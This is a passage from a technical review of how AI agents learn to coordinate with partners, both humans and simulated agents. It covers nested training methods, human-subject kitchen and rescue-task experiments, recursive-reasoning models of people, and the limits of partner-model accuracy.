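The NestRL agent uses a recurrent neural network instead of explicit beliefs. This network compresses everything the agent has seen and done into a list of numbers, and a second network chooses the next action from those numbers and the current view of the kitchen. Nobody specifies what the numbers should mean. They might represent a belief such as "this partner is waiting for me", or a rule of thumb such as "if nothing has moved by step 4, pick something up". Both would earn the same reward if they led to the same actions.

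### A theorem about private signals

Biswas and colleagues chose frozen partners because agents that learn together often invent private codes. For example, two agents might come to use two steps to the left as a sign for tomato and carrot, but a stranger would mistake the steps for wandering.

They call a pair of strategies a signalling convention if it relies on such an arbitrary code and works with no other successful strategy. They prove that nested training never produces one. The scripts contain no private codes. A level-1 player that does as well as possible with each script must be compatible with all of them, so it can't be using a code that only one partner understands. The same argument applies to the level-2 agent and its level-1 partners, and to each higher level.

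The proof needs three assumptions. Two are easy to satisfy, since a designer can check that three short scripts contain no codes and can freeze the lower levels. The third is much stronger, because it requires that a single strategy be a perfect match for every partner in the pool and that training find it. The agent must therefore lose no reward by having to work out which partner it has met. This fails in the leader-follower kitchen, where the expected reward is 8.875 for a robot that already knows its cook and 8.05 for one that has to find out. Training is also imperfect, since the level-2 agent succeeded in about 95% of games with its practice partners.

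The theorem also depends heavily on its definition of a signalling convention, which covers only codes that exclude everyone else. A strategy that succeeds with several different partners therefore can't be one. But the theorem doesn't rule out a habit that all ten level-1 players share because they were trained the same way, and that a person wouldn't have. Experiments are needed to show how the agents do with strangers.

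### Results with simulated strangers

Biswas and colleagues compared six network designs. They trained each one first with the scripts alone and then with the nested method, and tested it with adaptive partners it had not encountered in training.

| Design | Success after training with scripts | Success after nested training |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
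| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |

The designs differ mainly in how they represent the partner. PACE, for example, learns to recognise which training partner it is playing with, and LIAMX learns to predict what the partner will see and do. The five rival designs were able to make a salad, since they had succeeded about 95% of the time with scripted partners, but they had trouble with partners who also adapted.

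All six designs improved with nested training. This is the best evidence for the method because each row of the table compares results from the same network. In tests across the ten partners, the gains were significant for every design except PACE and LILI. Three designs scored higher than NestRL's own, but scores can't be compared across designs because each was tested with partners of its own design.

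A fixed script might do just as well with these partners, because the level-1 players learned by following scripts and are used to a teammate who makes the same salad every time. Figures from a second game, in which two players must pick up the same one of three fruits at the same moment, support this. Level-1 players succeeded with the scripts in 93% to 95% of games, while the level-2 agent succeeded with adaptive strangers in 86%. But two scripts that want different fruits always fail, and the level-2 agent has learned to work with both kinds of partner, since it also succeeded with scripts in 94% of games. The best rival, trained only with scripts, succeeded with adaptive strangers in 58%.

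Biswas and colleagues also built a harder kitchen with six recipes, in which each partner could make only two. The level-2 agent succeeded 77% of the time, and the other designs 28% to 41%. This gap is weaker evidence about nesting than the results in the table, because the other designs had trained only with scripted partners. Nested training had raised their success rates by 20 to 57 percentage points in the first kitchen, and it might have helped them here too.

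A language model, GPT-6.1, played in both kitchens without practice, using ready-made skills such as "chop" and "deliver". It succeeded 89% of the time when the partner could make anything, more often than NestRL's agent. In the harder kitchen, where partners' abilities differed, it succeeded 33% of the time. Its success there rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth, so it slowly learned what the partner could make.

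Agents that had trained together succeeded in every game with each other but in only 18.75% of games with partners from other training runs. Even two agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed together, which suggests that they relied on something besides the recipe. The nested agents lost between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. However, each nested agent had practised with ten partners and each co-trained agent with only one, so some of the difference may come from the variety of partners rather than the ordering of levels.

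### Waiting, leading and probing

The level-1 players learned to wait for their partner to commit to a recipe first. When paired with a script whose recipe they didn't know, they committed after the script in 85.5% of games. When two level-1 players are paired, both tend to wait. This explains the 63% in the table, because NestRL's own design, when trained only with scripts, is a level-1 player.

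The level-2 agent had practised with players who wait, and learned to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6% of games, typically by five steps. When it led, its partner first picked up an ingredient for the same recipe 84% of the time. The rival designs went first in 23% to 46% of games after training with scripts, and in 73% to 94% after nested training.

The level-2 agent succeeded in 88.7% of the games it led by going first and 83.1% of those it didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This comparison excludes games in which neither player acted on a complete pair of choices by plating a recipe. It therefore misses the games in which both players waited until time ran out, and leading may help mostly by preventing those.

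In the six-recipe kitchen, a confident leader could easily pick something the partner couldn't make. The agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it without committing to anything. Partners responded after a median of 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they couldn't. The agent almost always waited for the partner to show a usable ingredient before putting its own ingredient on the plate.

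This looks like the information-gathering that an I-POMDP would produce, but it rarely led to success when the agent's first ingredient was wrong. The first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of games, perhaps because the agent remembered earlier games with the same partner. When the first ingredient was wrong, the agent switched to a suitable one 61% of the time. It succeeded in 21% of the games where it switched and in none where it didn't. So only about one in eight games with a wrong first ingredient produced a salad, and nearly all of the agent's successes began with a suitable one.

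### When one convention is better than another

All the recipes in NestRL's kitchens are worth the same. But in a real kitchen, a new chef may find the others using a poor routine and have to decide whether to follow it or suggest a better one. Sriraman and colleagues train agents for this situation in a fuller version of *ConventionPlay* from October 2026.

One method first trains many players with fixed habits, pairs each with every other, and groups together those that succeed with the same partners. Each group is a convention. The method then trains level-1 players that can adapt to some conventions but not all. Finally, it trains a level-2 agent with both kinds of player, whereas NestRL's level-2 agent practises only with adaptive ones. At first, the agent cannot tell whether its partner will keep its fixed habits or can be led to a better convention.

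The agent learned to test its partner before giving in. In a 20-round matching game with a partner who always played the least valuable option, it held out for three to six rounds, while most other methods gave in after one to three. When conventions differed in value, the agent earned 10% to 50% more with adaptive partners across three games. With fixed partners it earned up to 5% less, because the testing rounds were wasted.

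One of the three games is a simulated manufacturing job with five possible products. When all five were worth the same, a rival method called SyKLRBR scored well with fixed partners but very poorly with adaptive ones.

| Method | Score with fixed partners | Score with adaptive partners of limited ability |
|---|---|---|
| SyKLRBR, two levels | 87 | 6 |
| SyKLRBR, five levels | 88 | 9 |
| ConventionPlay | 83 | 83 |

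According to Sriraman and colleagues, the players were stuck repeating harmless actions, each waiting for the other to commit. SyKLRBR also trains in ordered levels, with each level responding to all the levels below it, and three extra levels barely helped. This suggests that ordering is not enough, and that the agent also has to practise with the right kinds of lower-level partner. A designer who wants the agent to work with people has to guess which kinds those are. Every partner in the *ConventionPlay* experiments was simulated.

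### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

Biswas and colleagues tested their agent with 25 people recruited online. Each participant played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, in varying order. They played in the kitchen with three recipes and earned a bonus for each round in which they delivered all five salads.

| Measure | PACE | NestRL | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games ending in a delivery | 52.0% | 79.6% | 0.024 |
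| "How rushed or hurried did you feel?" | 6.64 | 4.92 | 0.001 |
| "The agent adapted its behavior to coordinate with me" | 2.56 | 4.42 | 0.018 |
| "The agent proactively contributed to completing the recipe" | 2.92 | 4.24 | 0.071 |

The ratings are on a seven-point scale. People also found NestRL less frustrating and less mentally demanding. They did not rate it as significantly more proactive, which is a little surprising because it had learned to lead.

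The difference in deliveries is large on average but varies widely between participants. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 57 percentage points, twice the average gain, so a fair number of people probably did no better with NestRL than with PACE.

Deliveries rose over the five games of a round with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = 0.008). Biswas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent adapts to the person, but the person may equally have been adapting to the agent. Someone who notices that their partner always starts first, for example, can learn to follow. The delivery rate can't show whether the agent, the person or both learned.

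The study compared NestRL with only one other agent, PACE, which differs in both its network and its training. Both designs reached a little over 80% in simulation when both had nested training, so the training is a plausible cause of the gap between the agents when they played with people. Testing this would require participants to play with the same network trained both ways. A script that always makes the same salad would be a useful third partner, because it could do nearly as well as NestRL without learning if people are willing to follow it.

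The experiment also can't show what explicit nested beliefs would add. NestRL takes its order of training from the I-POMDP but drops the belief update and the planning. Nobody has compared NestRL in this kitchen with an agent that calculates what the person believes about it, and the scores don't show whether NestRL's memory contains information about those beliefs. Researchers could, for example, test whether the numbers in that memory predict which salad the partner expects the agent to make. If they didn't, the agent's success would depend on well-timed habits, which might fail with a person who doesn't wait and follow as the level-1 players do.

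## How well the models fit real people

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi argued that I-POMDP solutions are at least as good as comparable POMDP solutions, and usually better. They assumed that the agent's models of its partner are correct. For a human partner, this means assuming that the agent knows how many levels deep the person thinks, that the person learns by Bayes' rule, and that the person chooses the best action given their beliefs. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly with short games played for money.

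### How many levels people use

Doshi and Goodie (2009), in *Individual Decision-Making in Uncertain and Large-Scale Multi-Agent Environments*, describe data that Hedden and Zhang collected from 70 people playing general-sum games, in which one player's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss. At first, participants tended to assume that their opponent wasn't thinking about them, which is level 1 reasoning. If the opponent was thinking about them, they gradually learned to allow for it and moved to level 2.

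Doshi and Goodie expected people to think further ahead in a simpler game with direct competition and money at stake. In their game, two players take turns to stop or move on, and the point where they stop sets the first player's chance of winning. The second player wins otherwise, so the payoffs always add up to the same total. With illustrative numbers, it works like this:

- At A, the first player can stop with a 60% chance of winning, or move on to B.
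- At B, the second player can stop, which leaves the first player with 40%, or move on to C.
- At C, the first player can stop with 20%, or move on to D for 80%.

A "myopic" second player compares only B and C. It moves on to C, preferring to leave the first player with 20% rather than 40%, and the first player then moves to D for 80%. A "predictive" second player expects that last move and stops at B. The first player should therefore move on from A against a myopic opponent but stop at A against a predictive one, because 60% is better than 40%. Of the 24 ways to rank four outcomes, this is the only one in which the first move reveals which level of reasoning the first player attributes to the second.

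Doshi and Goodie recruited 162 people and dropped 26 who kept making mistakes in practice games. The remaining 136 always moved first. They thought they were playing another person, but the opponent was a program, myopic for 67 of them and predictive for 69. Each participant played 40 of the revealing games and 40 others in which the right first move was the same against either opponent. Someone who stopped every time would have chosen wrongly in many of the second 40. A correct choice earned 50 cents.

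About 96% of the people with a predictive opponent chose correctly in at least 87.5% of the revealing games, compared with about 17% of those with a myopic opponent. Most people assumed from the start that their opponent was looking ahead, so they were acting at level 2, and those who were wrong only partly corrected this assumption over 40 games. Giving half the participants a cover story about a drone, instead of just the bare game, made no significant difference.

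The new fixed-sum game was simpler than the general-sum game, its players were direct rivals, and they earned money for playing well. Any of these differences could explain the deeper reasoning.

### Slow learning and noisy choice

*Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning* (2012) fits a simplified I-POMDP to data from both kinds of game. Participants learned about their opponents slowly and often chose the worse action. The standard version would describe this behavior badly, so the fitted version adds two parameters to account for it. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) uses the same two parameters in a longer game, where people's choices were consistent with three levels of reasoning.

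The first parameter, γ, weakens the evidence in the belief update. For each model *m* of the opponent,

new b(m) ∝ old b(m) × P(observation | m)^γ

With γ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with γ = 0 the person learns nothing. Qu and colleagues fitted γ separately for people facing different opponents and got 0.16 for a myopic opponent, 0.05 for a predictive one and 0.22 for one that reasoned a level deeper. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at even odds between two models and sees a move that is nine times as likely under the first should become 90% sure of the first. With γ = 0.16, that nine-to-one evidence counts as only 1.4 to one, so they become 59% sure and would need about six such moves to reach 90%.

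The second parameter, λ, controls how reliably a person picks the better action. Economists call this rule quantal response:

P(a) = exp(λ · U(a)) / Σ exp(λ · U(a′)), summed over all available actions a′

U(a) is the expected value of the action. When λ = 0, every action is equally likely, and when λ is large, the person almost always picks the best one. If λ = 3 and one action is worth 1 more than the only alternative, the person picks it 95% of the time. If it is worth only 0.1 more, they pick it 57% of the time. So the rule predicts more mistakes when the actions are closer in value.

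Both parameters matter when a robot models what a cook believes about it. A robot that assumes the cook does ordinary Bayesian updating might expect the cook to understand its habits after one demonstration. If cooks learn as slowly as these players did, the robot would spend most of the meal overestimating what the cook knows about it.

Qu and colleagues also tried a version in which the participant expects the *opponent* to choose noisily. Participants thought they were playing a human, so they could treat a surprising move as a mistake instead of changing their mind about how far ahead the opponent was thinking. The table shows each model's mean squared error in predicting how well people's choices suited their opponent.

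| Model | Myopic opponent | Deepest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0041 | 0.4502 |
| I-POMDP, noisy participant | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| I-POMDP, noisy participant who expects a noisy opponent | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.0123 | 0.0082 |

Both I-POMDPs fitted much better than weighted fictitious play, which relies only on the opponent's past moves. Allowing for a noisy opponent significantly improved the fit only for people facing a myopic opponent (p = 0.015). A close fit doesn't mean that people carry out these calculations, and *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning* doesn't claim they do.

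### Goals that include fairness

A partner model can also be wrong about what a person wants. In *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, Ray, King-Casas and colleagues (2008) studied a game in which an investor receives $20 in each of ten rounds and can pass any part of it to a trustee. The amount passed is tripled, and the trustee decides how much to give back. If both players cared only about money, the trustee would return nothing in the last round, so the investor, expecting this, would invest nothing in that round. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier round, and nobody would invest at all. Yet real investors pass money to trustees, who give some of it back.

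The model handles this by putting feelings about inequality into the player's reward. If *x* is the player's own money and *y* is the other player's,

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The parameter α measures envy and β measures guilt. When a trustee is already ahead, keeping one more dollar raises *x* by 1 and widens the gap by 2, so it changes U by 1 − 2β. A trustee with β = 0.3 gains 0.4 by keeping the dollar, but one with β = 0.7 would lose 0.4, so they give the dollar back.

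Each player is uncertain about the other's type, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, chooses with some randomness and assumes that the other thinks one level less deeply. In one simulated game, the investor passed $15 to a trustee with low guilt, who returned $30. The investor's probability that the trustee was fair rose from 50% to about 75%, and the investor passed all $20 in the next round. The trustee then returned less. A generous act early in the game may therefore come from a fair-minded trustee or from a selfish one who is thinking ahead.

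Ray and colleagues used the model to classify about 200 people, in 48 pairs who didn't know each other's identity and 54 pairs who had met. It labelled 48% of the anonymous trustees as cooperative, and 30% of those who had met their investor. To check the labels, the researchers simulated 450 pairs whose true types they knew. The method generally recovered whether a trustee was cooperative, but it tended to overestimate how many levels deep the trustee was thinking, and often classified selfish level-1 trustees as level 2. This suggests that, at least in this game, the depth of someone's reasoning is harder to infer from behaviour than their goals. Ray and colleagues don't claim that only their model could describe the data.

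### From rivals to partners

Almost all of this evidence comes from games in which the players' interests at least partly conflict. In joint work, people might reason either more or less deeply. A shared reward is as easy to keep track of as a fixed-sum one, since each player's payoff follows directly from the other's. If Doshi and Goodie's participants thought further ahead because the payoffs were simple, cooks might do so too. But a cook has no reason to outwit a helpful robot, and can often just tell it what to do. The participants also believed they were playing a person, so their habit of assuming a far-sighted opponent may not extend to machines.

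These games also leave out other parts of the I-POMDP. In Doshi and Goodie's game, both players could see the payoffs and the state of play, so neither had to work out what the other had observed. A good fit supports the idea of nested reasoning about choices, but gives little evidence about how people track what a partner has seen.

People who follow a simple habit can also appear to be reasoning about their opponent. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* examines matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Many children and adults seemed to be modelling their opponent, but the analysis also often classified participants as reacting only to the previous round. Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, suggest that the usual games are too simple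 to need theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires. On their account, this ability becomes useful when the game itself keeps changing. Work in a kitchen is closer to a changing game than to one repeated 40 times, because the dish, tools and ingredients differ from day to day.

Some evidence comes from games that mix cooperation and competition. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back. In *Dynamic Particle Allocation to Solve Interactive POMDP Models for Social Decision Making*, Vallam, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) recorded 22 people playing in pairs or groups of four for 30 rounds, then replaced one player with a program. A level-1 I-POMDP predicted the others' contributions with an average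 error of 0.417 in pairs and 0.419 in groups, compared with 0.447 and 0.450 for an ordinary POMDP.

That is an improvement of about 7%, though some of it may be due to the two programs' different solution methods. The people's moves were recorded beforehand, so the people could not react to the program. The comparison therefore tests prediction but not teamwork.

In *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) tested whether better models of people lead to better results. They fitted models to people's behaviour in a negotiation game, built computer players from those models, and had them negotiate with new participants. The players built on better models were more successful.

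### A null result in a rescue task

Seow and colleagues ran the closest thing to this test in a purely cooperative task. Their medic and firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, at the same moment and without talking. The number of people they can save depends on each room's size, its distance from the entrance and the intensity of the fire:

- The firefighter saves up to 40 − fire − 0.05 × distance.
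- The medic saves up to 70 − 5 × fire − 0.1 × distance alone, or 70 − fire − 0.1 × distance with the firefighter in the same room.
- The total for a shared room can't exceed the number of people in it, which is 150 / (1 + exp(−0.01 × (size − 400))).

For example, two identical rooms of size 400 at distance 100 might each have 75 people inside. If the fire intensity is 8, the two players save 27 + 20 = 47 people by splitting up and 75 by staying together. If the intensity is 1, they save 34 + 55 = 89 by splitting up and still only 75 by staying together. In the second case, neither room is better, and each player just has to choose the room the other player doesn't.

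Nobody told the players these formulas. IBL-L1, the program that ignores its partner's choices, estimates a room's value as an average of past payoffs, weighted toward recent and frequent experiences and toward rooms that resemble the current one. IBL-L2, which uses a copy of IBL-L1 to predict its partner, also records which room the partner chose.

In simulation, the best teams paired an IBL-L1 program with an IBL-L2 program. The advantage was clearest when the two had to split up, because two programs that reason the same way tend to choose the same room. Seow and colleagues therefore expected people to do better with IBL-L2 than with IBL-L1, if people learned roughly as IBL-L1 does.

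The analysis covers 194 of the 240 people recruited online. The other 46 failed attention checks or gave nonsensical answers. Each participant played 90 rounds with one of four partners. The scores below run from 0, the worst possible outcome of a round, to 1, the best.

| Partner | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.86 |
| IBL-L1, which ignores the person | 0.65 |
| IBL-L2, which predicts the person | 0.64 |
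| Random | 0.54 |

The difference between the two learning programs was not significant (p = 0.246). An optimal partner raised the score by more than 0.2, so the task left room for improvement, but the program that modelled the person achieved none of it.

Seow and colleagues attributed the problem to poor predictions. With its standard settings, the model of the person matched at most 65% of people's choices, even at the end of the experiment, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When IBL-L2 was aiming for a different room from the person's, it ended up in the same one about a third of the time. The researchers then fitted five of the model's parameters to each participant, including how fast memories fade and how much weight each feature of a room gets. The match rose to 80% by the fifth block of three rounds. But they fitted those parameters using each person's full record, so a program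 working with someone new couldn't have reached 80% that early.

A follow-up simulation replayed the recorded choices with the adjusted models. IBL-L2 now did better in the rounds where the pair had to split up, and its advantage grew over time (p < 0.05). The adjusted IBL-L1 did worse in those rounds because it had become better at imitating the person, so it picked the same room more often. The recorded choices couldn't change in response to the new partner, so the simulation doesn't show how a live team would have done.

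Another limit of the experiment is that participants could not see which room their partner had chosen. Seow and colleagues hid this to keep people from modelling the program, but this also prevented mutual adaptation. People's bonuses depended only on the rounds in which one room was clearly better whatever the partner did, so they had no financial reason to coordinate in the others. The null result therefore applies to a one-sided partner model with generic settings. It does not test second-order beliefs, because IBL-L2 has none. Some participants may still have tried to anticipate their partner, in which case IBL-L2 had the wrong kind of model and not just the wrong parameters.

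### When every partner model is wrong

IBL-L2 had only one model of the person. A robot with several models can shift its belief towards the one that fits best, but Bayes' rule only compares those models with one another.

Suppose a robot has two models of a cook. The stew-maker uses the pan 90% of the time and the bowl otherwise, and the salad-maker does the reverse. The real cook is making a warm salad and uses the pan 60% of the time. Over 20 actions, the robot sees the pan 12 times and the bowl 8 times. Each use of the pan multiplies the odds of "stew" by 9 and each use of the bowl divides them by 9, so starting from even odds, they end up at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The robot is now more than 99.9% sure that it is helping a stew-maker, so it gives the pan a 90% chance at every step and will be wrong about four times in ten. It has no model with the correct 60%, which would have made those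 20 actions about 500 times as probable as the stew-maker model does.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) proposes a way to test a model without comparing it to other models. The agent simulates what a partner who fits the model would have done, then measures how unusual the real partner's actions are by comparison. A stew-maker would use the bowl eight or more times out of 20 only about once in 2,400 runs, so the robot should reject the stew-maker model, however strongly it favours that model over the other. It can then try new models or fall back on a cautious plan. The defence that Alon and colleagues gave their receiver works on the same principle.

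A person who changes habits causes a different failure. If one model always predicts the bowl and the other always predicts the pan, both give zero probability to a cook who uses each once, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Albrecht and colleagues also study an update that adds up the probabilities of a partner's actions instead of multiplying them. This update can handle a cook who switches, but it can be inaccurate for one who doesn't. If the cook always uses the bowl, and the models are "always the bowl" and "the bowl half the time", each action adds 1 to the first score and ½ to the second, so the robot's belief in the right model settles at two thirds.

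An agent's starting beliefs can also have lasting effects, even when the right model is on its list. In Albrecht and colleagues' simulations, the agent often identified its partner within three to five rounds. Its starting beliefs still affected its long-run payoff, because they had influenced its first few actions and the partner had already adapted to those.

An agent can choose well even if its models of its partner are wrong. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the agent has to match its partner's move once. One of the agent's models predicts "always right" and the other predicts "left, right, right", repeated. Each is correct only about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" on the second move, so the agent succeeds then whichever model it believes. If its only model were "right, left, right, left", it would choose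 the opposite of its partner's move forever while expecting to succeed each time.

Albrecht and colleagues call a set of models critical if it can trap the agent in a loop of this kind. For sets that aren't critical, they prove a series of guarantees by comparing the agent with an ideal one that knows its partner's true behaviour:

- If every action the agent chooses has some real chance of leading to success, it has a chance of finishing whenever the ideal agent does.
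- If it only ever enters states that the ideal agent might also enter, it is certain to finish whenever the ideal agent is.
- If it only chooses actions that the ideal agent might also choose, and doesn't discount later success, it is exactly as likely to finish.

The strongest result is that if the two agents move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, they are also equally likely to finish within any given number of steps.

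All of these conditions concern the agent's actions, so its predictions can be wrong as long as its actions are right. In the leader-follower kitchen, waiting once is the best plan whenever the probability that the partner is a follower is between 0.43 and 0.77. If the true probability is 0.5, a robot that believes it is 0.7 still waits once and loses nothing. A robot that believes it is 0.9 commits immediately and expects to do well, but earns an average of 7.0 instead of 8.05.

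To check these conditions in advance, a designer must know how the partner actually behaves. Including a model that learns from scratch, such as one that counts the partner's actions, helps the agent eventually escape a loop. The proofs also assume that everyone can see the state of the world and each other's actions, and Albrecht and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for I-POMDPs.

### Accurate predictions and good teamwork

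Seow and colleagues' diagnosis suggests that a partner model is ready to use once it is accurate enough. In October 2026, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, argued that no single level of accuracy can settle this. Their first reason is the cost of mistakes. Suppose that acting on a correct belief about a teammate gains 1, compared with not acting on any belief, and acting on a wrong one loses *L*. Acting helps on average only if the accuracy is above

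L / (1 + L)

If fetching the right ingredient saves a minute and fetching the wrong one wastes two, the robot has to be right more than 67% of the time to save time on average. If a wrong ingredient wastes 19 minutes, it has to be right more than 95% of the time. Acting on a model with 65% accuracy saves time on average if a mistake wastes less than about 1.9 times as much time as a correct prediction saves. With 80% accuracy, the mistake has to waste less than four times as much.

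Beaumaster and Schrater used simulated teams to measure how accurate guesses about a partner must be before acting on them helps. One of their tasks was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another hints. They gave each player a hidden convention for interpreting hints. When teams had five lives, acting on guesses about these conventions helped if the guesses were more than 62% accurate. The threshold was about 85% when teams had only one life, because a single mistake could end the game with no points.

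The kind of error matters as well. In a second task, a coordinator assigned jobs to twelve workers with hidden preferences. Its classifiers were right about only 42% to 53% of the workers, well below the threshold, yet acting on their output helped in 33 of 35 tests. Fewer than 0.4% of their errors were the kind that did real damage.

The second reason is that errors often occur together. For example, a soup might end up too salty only if the robot wrongly thinks both that the cook hasn't salted it and that the cook will taste it before serving. If each belief is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, this happens 4% of the time. If both errors come from the same misheard sentence, it happens 20% of the time. When either error alone would spoil the dish, shared errors instead reduce the failures from 36% to 20%. Each belief is right 80% of the time in all four cases. Beaumaster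 and Schrater prove that once wrong beliefs interact like this and can do harm, no rule based on accuracy alone gives the right decision about every partner model.

They also had language models infer the Hanabi players' conventions from a transcript. For players who had received a hint, the error rate was 32% with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies of the same model would all misread such a player was 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. A robot that asks the same language model three times what the cook is thinking therefore gains little protection against misreading the cook.

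Beaumaster and Schrater recommend testing how a model's errors affect the team. A designer replays the task with deliberately wrong beliefs, one or two at a time, and records how much each reduces the score. They combined these results with data on which errors a language model makes together, and used both to decide which models to approve. Across 20 random splits of the data, this method approved no model whose harm was statistically clear, while an accuracy threshold approved at least one in every split. All the teams were simulated, so the thresholds don't account for how errors might affect a human teammate's trust or patience.

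Experiments with people use other measures of a good partner besides accuracy, and these can disagree too.

| Measure | What it records | Where it disagreed with another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | what the pair achieved | teams in Natarajan and colleagues' first study scored highest with the robot that took control, which most people liked least |
| Prediction accuracy | how often the agent is right about its partner | Beaumaster and Schrater's classifiers helped despite low accuracy, and a Hanabi program that passed the accuracy threshold did harm |
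| Workload | how demanding the job feels | people found a robot that tracked their intentions less tiring, but felt safer with one that they controlled |
| Perceived adaptiveness | whether the agent seems to adjust | people rated NestRL as more adaptive than PACE, but the deliveries can't show which side was adapting |

Team reward can hide extra work by the person. If the robot keeps fetching the wrong vegetables and the cook puts them back, dinner may still be ready on time, and an experimenter would discover the problem only by asking the cook about workload. Perceived adaptiveness can also mislead, because a cook who has learned to follow the robot's fixed routine may think the robot adjusted. To find out which of them adapted, an experimenter could ask the cook to change the dish without warning and see whether the robot follows.
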